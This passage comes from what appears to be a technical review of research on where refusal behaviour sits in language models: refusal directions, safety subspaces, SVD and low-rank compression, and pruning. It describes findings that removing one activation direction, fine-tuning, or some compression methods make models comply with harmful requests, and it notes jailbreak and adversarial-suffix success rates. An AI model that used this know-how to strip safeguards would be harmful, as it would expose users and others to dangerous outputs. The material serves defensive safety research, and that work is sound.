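In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of these refusals involved crime or hate speech, while others involved requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

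These similarities are still compatible with a strong common direction. If every pair of 11 unit vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.5, a single shared direction would account for 55% of their total squared length, and each of the other ten dimensions would account for about 4.5%.

Strengthening any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more, but the style of refusal varied. Some directions produced moral objections, while others made the model express confusion or point out that it was not human. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act on one shared control. Part of their evidence is weak, because at the main strengths they report, the models refused nearly everything, harmful or not, which left little room for the directions to differ in refusal rate. Better evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features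 from a large learned set. The 11 kinds of refusal shared a small core of features and differed in a longer list of specialized ones.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety training changes activations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Then they fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones,

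x_new ≈ Mx_old + b,

and computed the SVD of M − I, where I is the identity matrix. If training had left the activations unchanged, M − I would be zero.

In later layers, the first component of the change in activations from training predicted well whether the model would refuse. Smaller components responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. The leading components of the trained model's activations did not predict refusal, so a behavior can rank first in the spectrum of a change without appearing near the top of the spectrum of the activations themselves. Refusal's high rank in the change is unsurprising because the training examples consistently pushed the model toward refusing jailbreaks.

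Pan and colleagues also searched the first 100 components in each layer for the one that best predicts refusal. The best components were almost as accurate as the refusal direction, despite being nearly perpendicular to it. Picking the best of 100 exaggerates accuracy somewhat, and a direction can predict refusal without causing it.

### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a subspace specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the top singular directions of the weight change from alignment training. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either math problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of the new weight change along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should matter more for the harmful training than for the math.

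The top directions generally made both kinds of training slightly more effective than random directions did. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping the top 75% of directions from the harmful training gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random choices. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of the random choices scored slightly higher than the top directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces. The subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for the harmless set.

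This is good evidence that the leading directions serve many purposes, but it doesn't rule out a single refusal direction. If two 100-dimensional subspaces share 99 dimensions, their overlap is 99%, but the dimension they don't share could still determine whether the model refuses. The team might also have missed a refusal direction along which activations vary only a little, because it compared only the leading directions.

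### Ranking directions by output on refusals

The output spectrum that Wei and colleagues compute on refusals ranks directions by how much a layer writes along them. If sⱼ is the j-th singular value of the layer's outputs WX, then output direction j holds

sⱼ² / Σₖ sₖ²

of the layer's total squared output on refusals.

The top direction matters for far more than refusal. When the team removed this one direction out of 4,096 from the matrices of Llama-2-7B-chat, average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to 0.38. Guessing would give about 0.375, so the model had lost nearly all the ability these tests measure.

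This makes sense because refusals are ordinary sentences, so a layer does much of the same computation to produce them as to produce any other text. The top direction may also be mostly the layer's average output, since the method does not subtract the mean. If a model lost refusals along with everything else, we would learn nothing about safety in particular.

To find more specific directions, the team looked for ones that matter for refusals but lie outside the main output directions for ordinary instructions. They found fewer than 100, about 2.5% of the total, and refusals depended on them much more than accuracy did.

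The team chose these safety-specific directions to contribute little to the output on ordinary instructions. That doesn't mean they have small singular values in W, because an output direction of WX is usually a combination of many of W's left singular vectors uᵢ, some of which may have large singular values.

The team also removed the directions that contributed least to the output on refusals. This made the model slightly more resistant to attacks that change how it samples its answers. Results were inconsistent for adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to a prompt to get around refusal, perhaps because the team had designed the suffixes for the original model.

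Wei and colleagues compare this improvement to the one Sharma and colleagues found in factual recall after truncating a matrix. Both removed the lowest-ranked directions, but Wei and colleagues ranked directions by how much refusals used them, so they removed the ones that refusals used least. Truncating by the singular values of W could remove directions that refusals rely on.

### Scoring the singular vectors of the weights

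Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, apply this measure to the singular vectors of W, which brings it closer to what truncation removes. Let U_safe hold the top 128 output directions on refusals, and U_util the top 128 on ordinary instructions. For each output singular vector uᵢ of W, they compute

safety importance: sᵢ = ‖U_safeᵀuᵢ‖²

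utility importance: tᵢ = ‖U_utilᵀuᵢ‖²

scoreᵢ = sᵢ − tᵢ.

Each importance is the fraction of uᵢ's squared length that lies in the corresponding subspace. A vector with a safety importance of 0.6 and a utility importance of 0.5 scores 0.1. A vector with a safety importance of 0.2 and a utility importance of 0.02 scores 0.18, so it ranks higher even though it overlaps less with the safety subspace. The team calls the highest-scoring vectors "safety-critical".

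The score doesn't include the singular value σᵢ, so a safety-critical vector could be anywhere in the spectrum. Components with large singular values tend to contribute more to a layer's output, which should raise both of their importance values, but subtracting one from the other cancels much of the increase.

Some vectors will score above zero almost regardless of the data. If W has full rank, the safety importances of all its output directions add up to 128, and so do the utility importances. The scores therefore add up to zero, so at least one must be positive unless they are all exactly zero.

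The ranking is fairly stable, however. When the team added a second collection of harmful requests, an average of 60% of the top-scoring vectors stayed the same. If 128 vectors were picked at random from 4,096 each time, about 3% would match. Some of this stability is automatic, because the larger collection included the old one and the utility data did not change.

Gu and colleagues then use the top 128 vectors as the starting point for safety training with a low-rank adapter:

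ΔW = U_k diag(a) V_kᵀ.

U_k and V_k start as the chosen output and input vectors, and the strengths (a) start at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged at first. The first update can change only the strengths. Later updates can also change the directions, so training isn't confined to the ones it started with.

The main comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ReFAT, a training method that simulates attacks on refusal. The team tested each model on 200 harmful requests, with no attack and with six kinds of jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as successful if the model complied in any of ten sampled answers.

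| Starting point for the adapter | Average attack success | Average utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 12.3% | 80.5 |
| Highest safety minus utility | 9.7% | 82.2 |
| Highest safety importance alone | 10.6% | 81.3 |
| Largest singular values | 10.5% | 81.4 |
| Random singular vectors | 10.6% | 80.9 |

Each percentage covers 1,400 tests. Attacks succeeded in 136 of them with the safety-critical vectors, compared with 147 for the largest singular values, 148 for random singular vectors and 172 for ordinary LoRA. So about two thirds of the improvement over ordinary LoRA came from starting with singular vectors, regardless of which ones. The remaining difference of about a dozen successes could easily be due to chance, especially if each figure comes from a single training run. Utility scores were also about one point higher with the safety-critical vectors.

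With CAT, another safety-training method, attack success was 10.2% for the safety-critical vectors and 15.8% for both the largest-value and the random ones, which looks like a much larger advantage. But the largest-value and random rows are identical in all seven safety figures. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to match that exactly, so one row is probably a copying error, and it isn't clear which row is right.

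The paper's main text doesn't report where the chosen vectors lie in the spectrum of W, and none of the comparisons starts from the smallest singular values. The ReFAT results suggest that the largest components are no better a starting point than random ones, but they can't show whether the model's existing refusals depend on small components. Listing the ranks of the chosen vectors would be a simple first step, but the vectors would also need to be weighted by σᵢ and by the inputs they receive, since the score accounts for neither.

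### Low-rank subspaces as a defense

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so several recent defenses try to identify a safety subspace and protect or restore it. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare an aligned model with an unsafe copy to estimate the weight change associated with safety. They keep only the part of that change whose output lies along the main output directions for refusals, and add it to the model that needs repair.

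In one test, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify news articles had reduced its refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, to 4%. The repair raised the rate to 100% and reduced accuracy on the news task only from 86% to 85%. RESTA, an earlier method that adds the whole safety weight change, reached a refusal rate of only 51% and reduced accuracy to 69%. Much of that weight change evidently had effects other than restoring refusals. But the main comparisons don't include a random subspace of the same size, so they can't show how much the choice of directions mattered.

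"Low-rank" can also mean many directions here. Zhou and colleagues choose the number for each matrix using entropy, which measures how evenly the output spreads over the directions. If direction i holds a fraction pᵢ of the squared output, it contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ, and the method keeps enough leading directions to reach a chosen share of the total entropy. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the squared output and 100 others hold 0.1% each. A threshold of 80% would keep 79 of the 101 directions.

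In their tests, refusals returned almost completely when the threshold was above 80%. At 50%, the repair was weaker, but giving the retained directions more weight made up for most of the difference. A smaller set of directions can therefore be enough to restore refusal if the repair weights them more heavily, even if the original model spreads the behavior across more directions.

*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) questions whether one fixed subspace can work for every fine-tuned model. It compares pairs of adapters trained on the same subject, one with safety data and one without, and uses the difference between them as a safety correction for that subject. Corrections for different subjects had a cosine similarity of only 0.028, although their effects on the activations were similar.

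These two findings are compatible. The cosine similarity of two rank-one corrections is the product of the similarity of their output directions and the similarity of their input directions. Two corrections could therefore have the same output direction and still have a similarity of 0.028 if their input directions are nearly orthogonal. The low similarity is evidence against a single correction for every model, but not necessarily against a shared set of output directions like the one in *LSSF*.

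Other defenses define the safety subspace from activations. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless. It builds a matrix from the activations on both kinds of text, subtracts each group's mean, and then adds as many as 32 copies of the difference between the means, each multiplied by five. The safety direction ranks near the top of this matrix because the method deliberately puts it there, which is reasonable for a defense but means the high rank isn't a finding about the model.

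Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* that a difference between means misses most of the relevant subspace. The difference is a single vector, so if safety depends on r independent directions, it can recover only one dimension, however much data is used. They instead build a subspace from sparse autoencoder features and start safety training there, which gave Gemma-2-9B a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 percentage points higher than full fine-tuning. This result calls for caution because, in experiments by Gu and colleagues, even random singular vectors were a better starting point than ordinary LoRA.

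### Which layers carry refusal

A compressed model could also lose refusals because it keeps too few components in the layers that matter most for refusal. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested which layers and matrices matter most by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They used two model pairs, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, and tested only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered.

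In the largest test, on the Qwen pair, copying all the MLP weights made the model refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 8 when copying the attention weights. It also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for attention. The MLP weights transferred more of the behavior, but this model has about seven times as many of them as attention weights, so refusal may not be especially concentrated in the MLPs relative to their size.

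Zong and colleagues then copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers, at each step adding the block that helped most. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, which covered both model pairs and three sets of prompts, but this result is not conclusive. In the Llama pair, copying that block alone produced two, zero and one refusals on the three sets of 30 prompts. In the larger Qwen test, it produced 13 refusals out of 100, only slightly more than the 11 from layers 20–23. Copying the second half of the network, which doesn't contain layers 8–11, produced 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half.

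A block's effect also depends on which others are present, so no layer has a fixed share of the behavior. In that larger test, six of the seven MLP blocks together produced 64 refusals, and adding the remaining block reduced the number to 61.

Other studies point to different layers, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Measure | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Refusals after copying weights | MLPs, with layers 8–11 often most effective |
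| Gu and colleagues | Number of vectors needed to reach a set share of the positive scores | MLPs and early layers |
| Wei and colleagues | Overlap between safety and utility directions | Less overlap in MLPs than in attention |
| Pan and colleagues | Number of directions in the activation change | Peak around layer 20 |

A higher number in Gu and colleagues' measure means that the scores are spread over more vectors, which doesn't imply greater importance for refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measures how much the weights change after safety training and finds the largest changes in the MLPs, especially in deeper layers. But the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on behavior.

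*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses localization to protect a model while it learns to reason. It penalizes shifts along a safety direction, averaged over a chosen set of layers M:

loss = L_CE + γ · (1/|M|) Σ_{ℓ∈M} d_ℓ².

L_CE is the ordinary training loss, d_ℓ is the shift in layer ℓ, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Reasoning training affected safety representations in many layers, but according to the paper, the change specific to safety was concentrated in a smaller group of layers.

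These experiments don't show where refusal sits in the spectrum, because copying or penalizing a whole layer affects large and small components together. A follow-up to the copying experiment could transfer only the part of the safety weight change that lies in a chosen band of the original matrix's singular directions. If transferring the band with the smallest singular values restored more refusals than transferring equally large changes in other bands, that would be evidence that small components matter especially for refusal.

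### What the share formula would have to show

A behavior can be low-dimensional, depending on just one direction out of 4,096, and still get most of its strength from the components of the weights with the largest singular values. To check where a refusal direction r of length 1 gets its strength, one could use the share formula from the first section and add up the shares of the components that truncation would drop.

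That sum needs to be compared with the baseline expected if r had no special relation to W, which is about the dropped components' share of the matrix's energy. In the random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that share is 11% for the bottom half and 38% for the bottom three quarters. For refusal to sit in the small components, the measured sum would have to be well above the baseline for the same matrix. This would have to hold in the layers that produce refusals, and for the several directions that Joad and colleagues found as well as the main one.

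Even a high sum would not be enough, because the formula assumes that inputs are equally strong in every direction. Let d be the average input to W on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Component i then contributes

cᵢ = σᵢ(r·uᵢ)(vᵢ·d)

to the difference that the matrix writes along r. These contributions add up exactly to the total, although some may be negative.

The inputs can completely change which components supply the difference. In the earlier example where two components had nearly equal shares, the small one would supply the whole difference if harmful and harmless requests differed only along v₂, and the large one would supply it if they differed only along v₁. The hypothesis holds only if most of the total comes from components that truncation would drop, and general ability depends on those components much less than refusal does.

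## Safety behavior after low-rank compression

Removing the small components from a real chat model and counting its refusals would test more directly whether refusal depends on them. Two studies come close. Asante and colleagues truncated real models, but the Llama model that supplied most of their results had no chat training. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied refusal in chat models, but compressed the models by pruning and quantization instead of truncation.

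### How compression methods choose what to drop

Plain SVD truncation breaks a model quickly. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) reports that LLaMA-7B has a perplexity of 19,438 when truncated this way to 80% of its parameters. At that size, a square matrix keeps 40% of its components. The intact model's perplexity is about 5.7. A model this damaged can't write sentences, so we couldn't learn anything about safety in particular by counting its refusals.

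Most current methods first scale each weight matrix W using the inputs it receives on a small sample of text, called the calibration set. *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Let the columns of X be a layer's inputs on the calibration text, and let S be a matrix with SSᵀ = XXᵀ. The method truncates WS instead of W, then multiplies the result by S⁻¹. The squared output error on that text equals the sum of the squared singular values dropped from WS, and no other matrix of the same rank has a smaller error. With this scaling, called whitening, the compressed LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.87 instead of 19,438.

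Whitening protects the components that the calibration text uses. In the earlier example with two components, whitening on the mixed data, averaged per input, changes the singular values from 10 and 1 to about 10 and 0.08, which makes the rare component even weaker relative to the common one. If the rare input made up 1% of the calibration text, its component's singular value would be 0.8, about ten times larger. In a real matrix with thousands of components, that increase could determine whether compression keeps a component.

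*Zero Sum SVD* also estimates how removing each component of WS would change the loss on the calibration text:

change in loss ≈ −σᵢ × (slope of the loss with respect to σᵢ).

Some of these estimates are negative, meaning that removing the component should improve the model. Within each matrix, the method removes the smallest remaining component first. It chooses between matrices so that the predicted changes cancel out, preferring components with the smallest predicted effect. A component that matters only for refusals would have almost no predicted effect on text without refusals, so the method would remove it soon after it became the smallest one left in its matrix.

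*GA-SVD* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) weights both sides of the matrix, using the matrix's inputs and how sensitive the model's predictions are to the matrix's outputs. Both are measured on text that a compressed model writes, and the sensitivity reflects how far that model's predictions differ from the original model's. But the calibration data are encyclopedia text, coding instructions and math problems, which give a model little reason to refuse. Adding harmful requests would be easy, and the method would then treat any departure from the original model's refusals as an error.

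The safety repair by Zhou and colleagues already calibrates a low-rank objective on harmful requests and safe replies. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) similarly argues that training a system to compress a model's input text only by reconstructing its meaning doesn't reward keeping the features that trigger refusal. However, a model compressed using a calibration set without refusals may still refuse, because refusals also rely on directions that ordinary text uses.

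The order of singular values is an imperfect guide to which components matter, even for common abilities. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* compares keeping the top k components of Llama-2-7B's matrices with letting training choose any k. At 80% of the original parameters, the components chosen by training did better on every dataset, by about 4% on open factual questions. At the unembedding, plain truncation did more harm than random truncation, but Xu found that whitened truncation did less harm than random truncation in most models.

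### How much general ability goes first

Any loss of safety has to be compared with the loss of general ability, which can be large even under mild compression. *LowRankArena* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five SVD-based methods at equal sizes. Compressing Llama-3.1-8B to 80% of its parameters with SVD-LLM, a whitening method, lowered the model's average score on seven multiple-choice tests from 71.6% to 51.6%. Guessing would give about 36%, so the model lost more than half of its score above chance. Its perplexity on web text rose from 9.1 to 80.9.

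Multiple-choice scores can fail to reflect this second kind of damage because the model doesn't have to write an answer. Tang and colleagues likewise found that SVD-LLM reduced performance on writing code more than on MMLU. A refusal is a written answer, so a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of whether a compressed model can still produce one.

A low score can also overstate what a model has lost. MoDeGPT was the best method overall on Llama-3.1-8B, but it cut accuracy on BoolQ's yes/no questions from 83% to 41%. Scores on most other tests fell far less. Shao and colleagues traced the BoolQ drop to the compressed model's strong preference for one of the two answers. The same could happen on a safety test that asks whether an action is wrong.

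### What Decomposed Trust measured

Asante and colleagues compressed LLaMA-2 13B Base and Qwen-2.5 7B. They compressed the LLaMA model with plain SVD, Fisher-weighted SVD and BASEL, which they describe as semantically guided. The only chat models they tested were uncompressed versions of LLaMA-2.

The compression levels of 70%, 50% and 30% are the shares kept of the sum of the singular values, not of the parameters. In a random square matrix, these levels would correspond to keeping about 44%, 28% and 15% of the components. The singular values of trained matrices are usually more concentrated in the top components, so somewhat fewer components would be kept.

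The table gives the results for plain SVD on LLaMA-2 13B. The paper has no figures for the empty cells.

| Test | Original | 70% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email details recalled from training data | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.02% | |
| Personal details leaked, no examples in the prompt | 5.7% | 47.3% | 56.6% | |
| Personal details leaked, after examples of refusing | 3.3% | 23.6% | 29.2% | |
| Refusals in that test | 49.3% | 49.0% | 40.8% | |
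| Moral judgments correct, no examples | 52.9% | 41.9% | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Moral judgments correct, with examples | 63.1% | 64.8% | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| Accuracy lost when questions are reworded to mislead | 37.5 points | 16.4 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Gap between groups in predicted high incomes | 0.01 points | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

Asante and colleagues don't report perplexity or accuracy on ordinary tasks for the compressed models, so we can't compare these results directly with the loss of general ability. Plain SVD would normally have ruined a model at these compression levels, yet the compressed models could still repeat personal details from a conversation. Further training after compression could explain this.

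**Privacy.** The compressed models recalled far fewer email addresses from their training data. They refused less than 1.4% of these requests, so they leaked less mostly because they failed to recall the addresses. This fits the earlier evidence that exact recitation is fragile. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the row labeled as the original model is identical to the paper's results for a version fine-tuned on math. But the ordinary base model's leak rate was 1.9%, still many times that of the compressed models.

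The other privacy test put personal details in the conversation and then asked for them. Asante and colleagues attribute the increase in leakage to damaged safety mechanisms. But without examples, the original model refused only 2.4% of requests, so lost refusals can explain at most about 2 points of the 51-point increase at the 50% level. Most of the increase must come from cases where the original model neither refused nor gave the details.

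When the prompt included examples of refusing, the original model refused about half the time. At the 70% level, plain SVD removed more than half of the components but left this rate almost unchanged, while leakage rose by 20 points. With BASEL at the same level, refusals fell from 49% to 9%, while accuracy on moral judgments with examples fell only from 63% to 60%. That is the clearest sign in the study of refusals falling before another ability. But BASEL doesn't select components by singular value alone, so this result isn't evidence about small components. The refusals were also imitations of the examples in the prompt, and refusals from safety training might depend on different components.

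The ethics questions have two possible answers, so the original model's score of 52.9% without examples is close to guessing. A model that had only lost its moral knowledge would also score about 50%, not 5%. Asante and colleagues say they scored only definite answers, which would mean the model reversed its judgments almost every time. It seems more likely that unusable answers counted as errors.

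The results with examples support this explanation, because examples show the model what format to use. At the 70% level, plain SVD scored slightly above the original and Fisher-weighted SVD 14 points above it, contrary to the paper's statement that performance stayed below the baseline. Wang and Bagci found a similar problem in models damaged by other means. When they asked for each answer twice in a fixed template, 83% of the errors at intermediate damage broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer.

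**Adversarial robustness.** This test compares accuracy on ordinary sentences with accuracy on versions altered to cause mistakes. In 19 of 27 combinations of method, compression level and task, the compressed model lost less accuracy than the original. But a model that gives every question the same answer also loses no accuracy when the wording changes. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the loss on a test of duplicate questions fell from 63.4 points to 0.02 at the 50% level, as it would if the model always gave the same answer. Accuracy on the unaltered sentences would show whether it did.

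**Fairness.** The test had models predict whether people had high incomes and measured how much the predictions differed by race, sex and age. The gaps generally grew with compression, though BASEL at the 50% level kept them below 0.1 points. The original model's gap of 0.01 points is suspiciously small and could mean that the model gave nearly everyone the same prediction. Damage to a model can also improve its fairness scores. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that one severe pruning of Llama-3.1-8B raised its fairness score from 36% to 72% but reduced its ethics score from 81% to 60%.

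Accuracy on moral judgments with examples is the best available proxy for general ability, because the task is simple classification and the examples show the model the format. At the 70% level of plain SVD, this accuracy was still intact, but recall of memorized emails had almost disappeared, leakage had risen sharply, and answers without examples had worsened. Refusals held steady until the 50% level, where they fell along with the accuracy. Robustness seemed to improve, but perhaps only because the models had stopped responding to the wording.

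### The refusal direction in compressed chat models

Chhabra and Khalili compressed Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two pruning methods and two quantization methods. Both pruning methods removed half of each model's weights. Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Wanda multiplies each weight's absolute value by the typical size of its input on calibration data and removes the weights with the smallest products.

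They then looked for a refusal direction in each compressed model with the method of Arditi and colleagues. They tried many layers and token positions and chose the direction that worked best on separate prompts. In every compressed model, removing a single direction made the model comply with many more harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Quantization left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. Pruning changed it more:

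| Model | Similarity to original direction | Harmful requests answered | With an adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, uncompressed | | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3, uncompressed | | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
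| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

In 2024, Hong and colleagues found that quantized models stayed safer than pruned ones. Chhabra and Khalili attribute this to the change in the refusal direction, but their own figures don't fit that explanation well. In both models, calibrating on refusals turned the direction further than calibrating on ordinary instructions did, but also gave better protection against suffix attacks. They also tested attacks only on models whose direction had changed, so the table can't show that the quantized models were safer.

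Much of the apparent turning may come from how the direction was chosen. In most of the pruned models, the best direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original model, and directions from different layers or positions could differ even within the original. Only Llama 3 calibrated on ordinary instructions kept the same layer and position after pruning, and its direction had a similarity of 0.90 to the original. Comparing activations at a fixed layer and position would show how far the direction really turned.

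The effect of the calibration data is more useful for judging SVD compression. At the same level of pruning, including refusals in the calibration data reduced the success of suffix attacks from 24% to 13% in Llama 2 and from 13% to 4% in Llama 3. Each figure comes from only 100 requests, but the success rate fell in both models. A similar comparison with whitened SVD would test whether it fails to preserve refusals when the calibration text contains none.

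To repair the pruned models, Chhabra and Khalili changed the attention output and MLP output matrices in one layer:

W_new = W + α r rᵀW,

where r is the original model's refusal direction and α is 0.01 or 0.02. This multiplies the layer's output along r by 1 + α‖r‖² and leaves all perpendicular output unchanged. In Llama 2 calibrated on ordinary instructions, the success of suffix attacks fell by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. In the magnitude-pruned model, the share of harmful requests answered fell only from 60% to about 48%. Accuracy on five ordinary tests changed by at most 2 points. But they didn't check whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests, which is an obvious risk of amplifying this direction.

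Applying the repair to a truncated model would also help test whether truncation had removed every component that writes along r. If it had, rᵀW would be zero and the repair would have nothing to amplify. If the repair restored refusals, some surviving components must still write along r.

### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test would compress a chat model and compare it with other damaged models of equal general ability. The choice of ability test matters. When *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, the model kept 84% of its original performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning. The paper also found that retained performance didn't indicate retained safety under pruning, quantization or distillation. Matching models on perplexity and at least one writing task would be more reliable than matching them on multiple-choice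 accuracy.

The method for detecting refusals must also work equally well before and after compression. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, write the measured refusal rate as

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π),

where π is the true rate, s is the share of refusals that the detector catches, and c is the share of other answers that it correctly classifies. Suppose a model truly refuses 90% of requests both before and after compression, and the detector never raises a false alarm. If compression changes the model's phrasing so that s falls from 95% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 85.5% to 72%, although the model refuses as often as before.

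Abbas and colleagues tested this on eight small models. In a sample that deliberately included known failures, a common keyword detector found only a third of the refusals that human labelers identified, and a corrected version found 80%. With the corrected version, 4-bit quantization seemed to reduce refusals by 4.7 points, but after they used the human labels to correct for classification errors, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 to 3.0 points. Chhabra and Khalili relied on keywords, so their figures may have a similar problem.

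Part of that gap arises because an answer that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful. It can be nonsense or a failed attempt to comply. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) counts failed attempts separately. On one set of jailbreaks, quantizing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised them from 10.5% to 12.8%, and compressing its working memory of the conversation instead raised them to 26.4%. A truncated model might produce even more failed attempts, and a keyword detector would count each one as a successful attack.

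The test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous. If a model refuses fewer of these as well as fewer harmful requests, it may have become less likely to refuse any request, or less able to write refusals. Abbas and colleagues include such harmless requests. UNICOMP does too, but it combines them with harmful requests in one safety score, so a model that refuses less in general could gain on the harmless requests what it loses on the harmful ones.

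Finally, the test needs a control that removes other components. Matching the number of components is not enough, because the smallest components hold much less energy than the same number chosen at random. It is better to adjust the control until it does as much general damage as the truncation. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) shows how much this matching matters. When it compared low-rank truncation in two models with random projections and noise of equal distortion, truncation harmed behavior more than every control in only 2 of 12 settings.

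| Study | Truncates singular components | Compares safety with general ability | Separates refusals from failed answers | Tests over-refusal | Uses a control of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asante and colleagues | Yes, mainly in a base model | No | Only in the privacy tests | No | No |
| Chhabra and Khalili | No | Reports both, without matching | No | Only when adding the refusal direction | No |
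| Abbas and colleagues | No | Reports both, without matching | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shao and colleagues | Yes | No safety tests | No safety tests | No safety tests | Compares methods at equal size |
| Wang and Bagci | No | No safety tests | No safety tests | No safety tests | Yes, random damage |

None of these studies meets all the conditions, but much of the material for a better one already exists. Shao and colleagues have released more than 3 TiB of compressed models, along with their perplexity and accuracy. Testing the instruction-tuned models on harmful and harmless requests would show whether SVD compression weakens refusal more than general ability. Finding out whether small components are responsible would still require truncating the original matrices by singular value, while leaving the models able to produce coherent text, and comparing the results with equally damaged controls.
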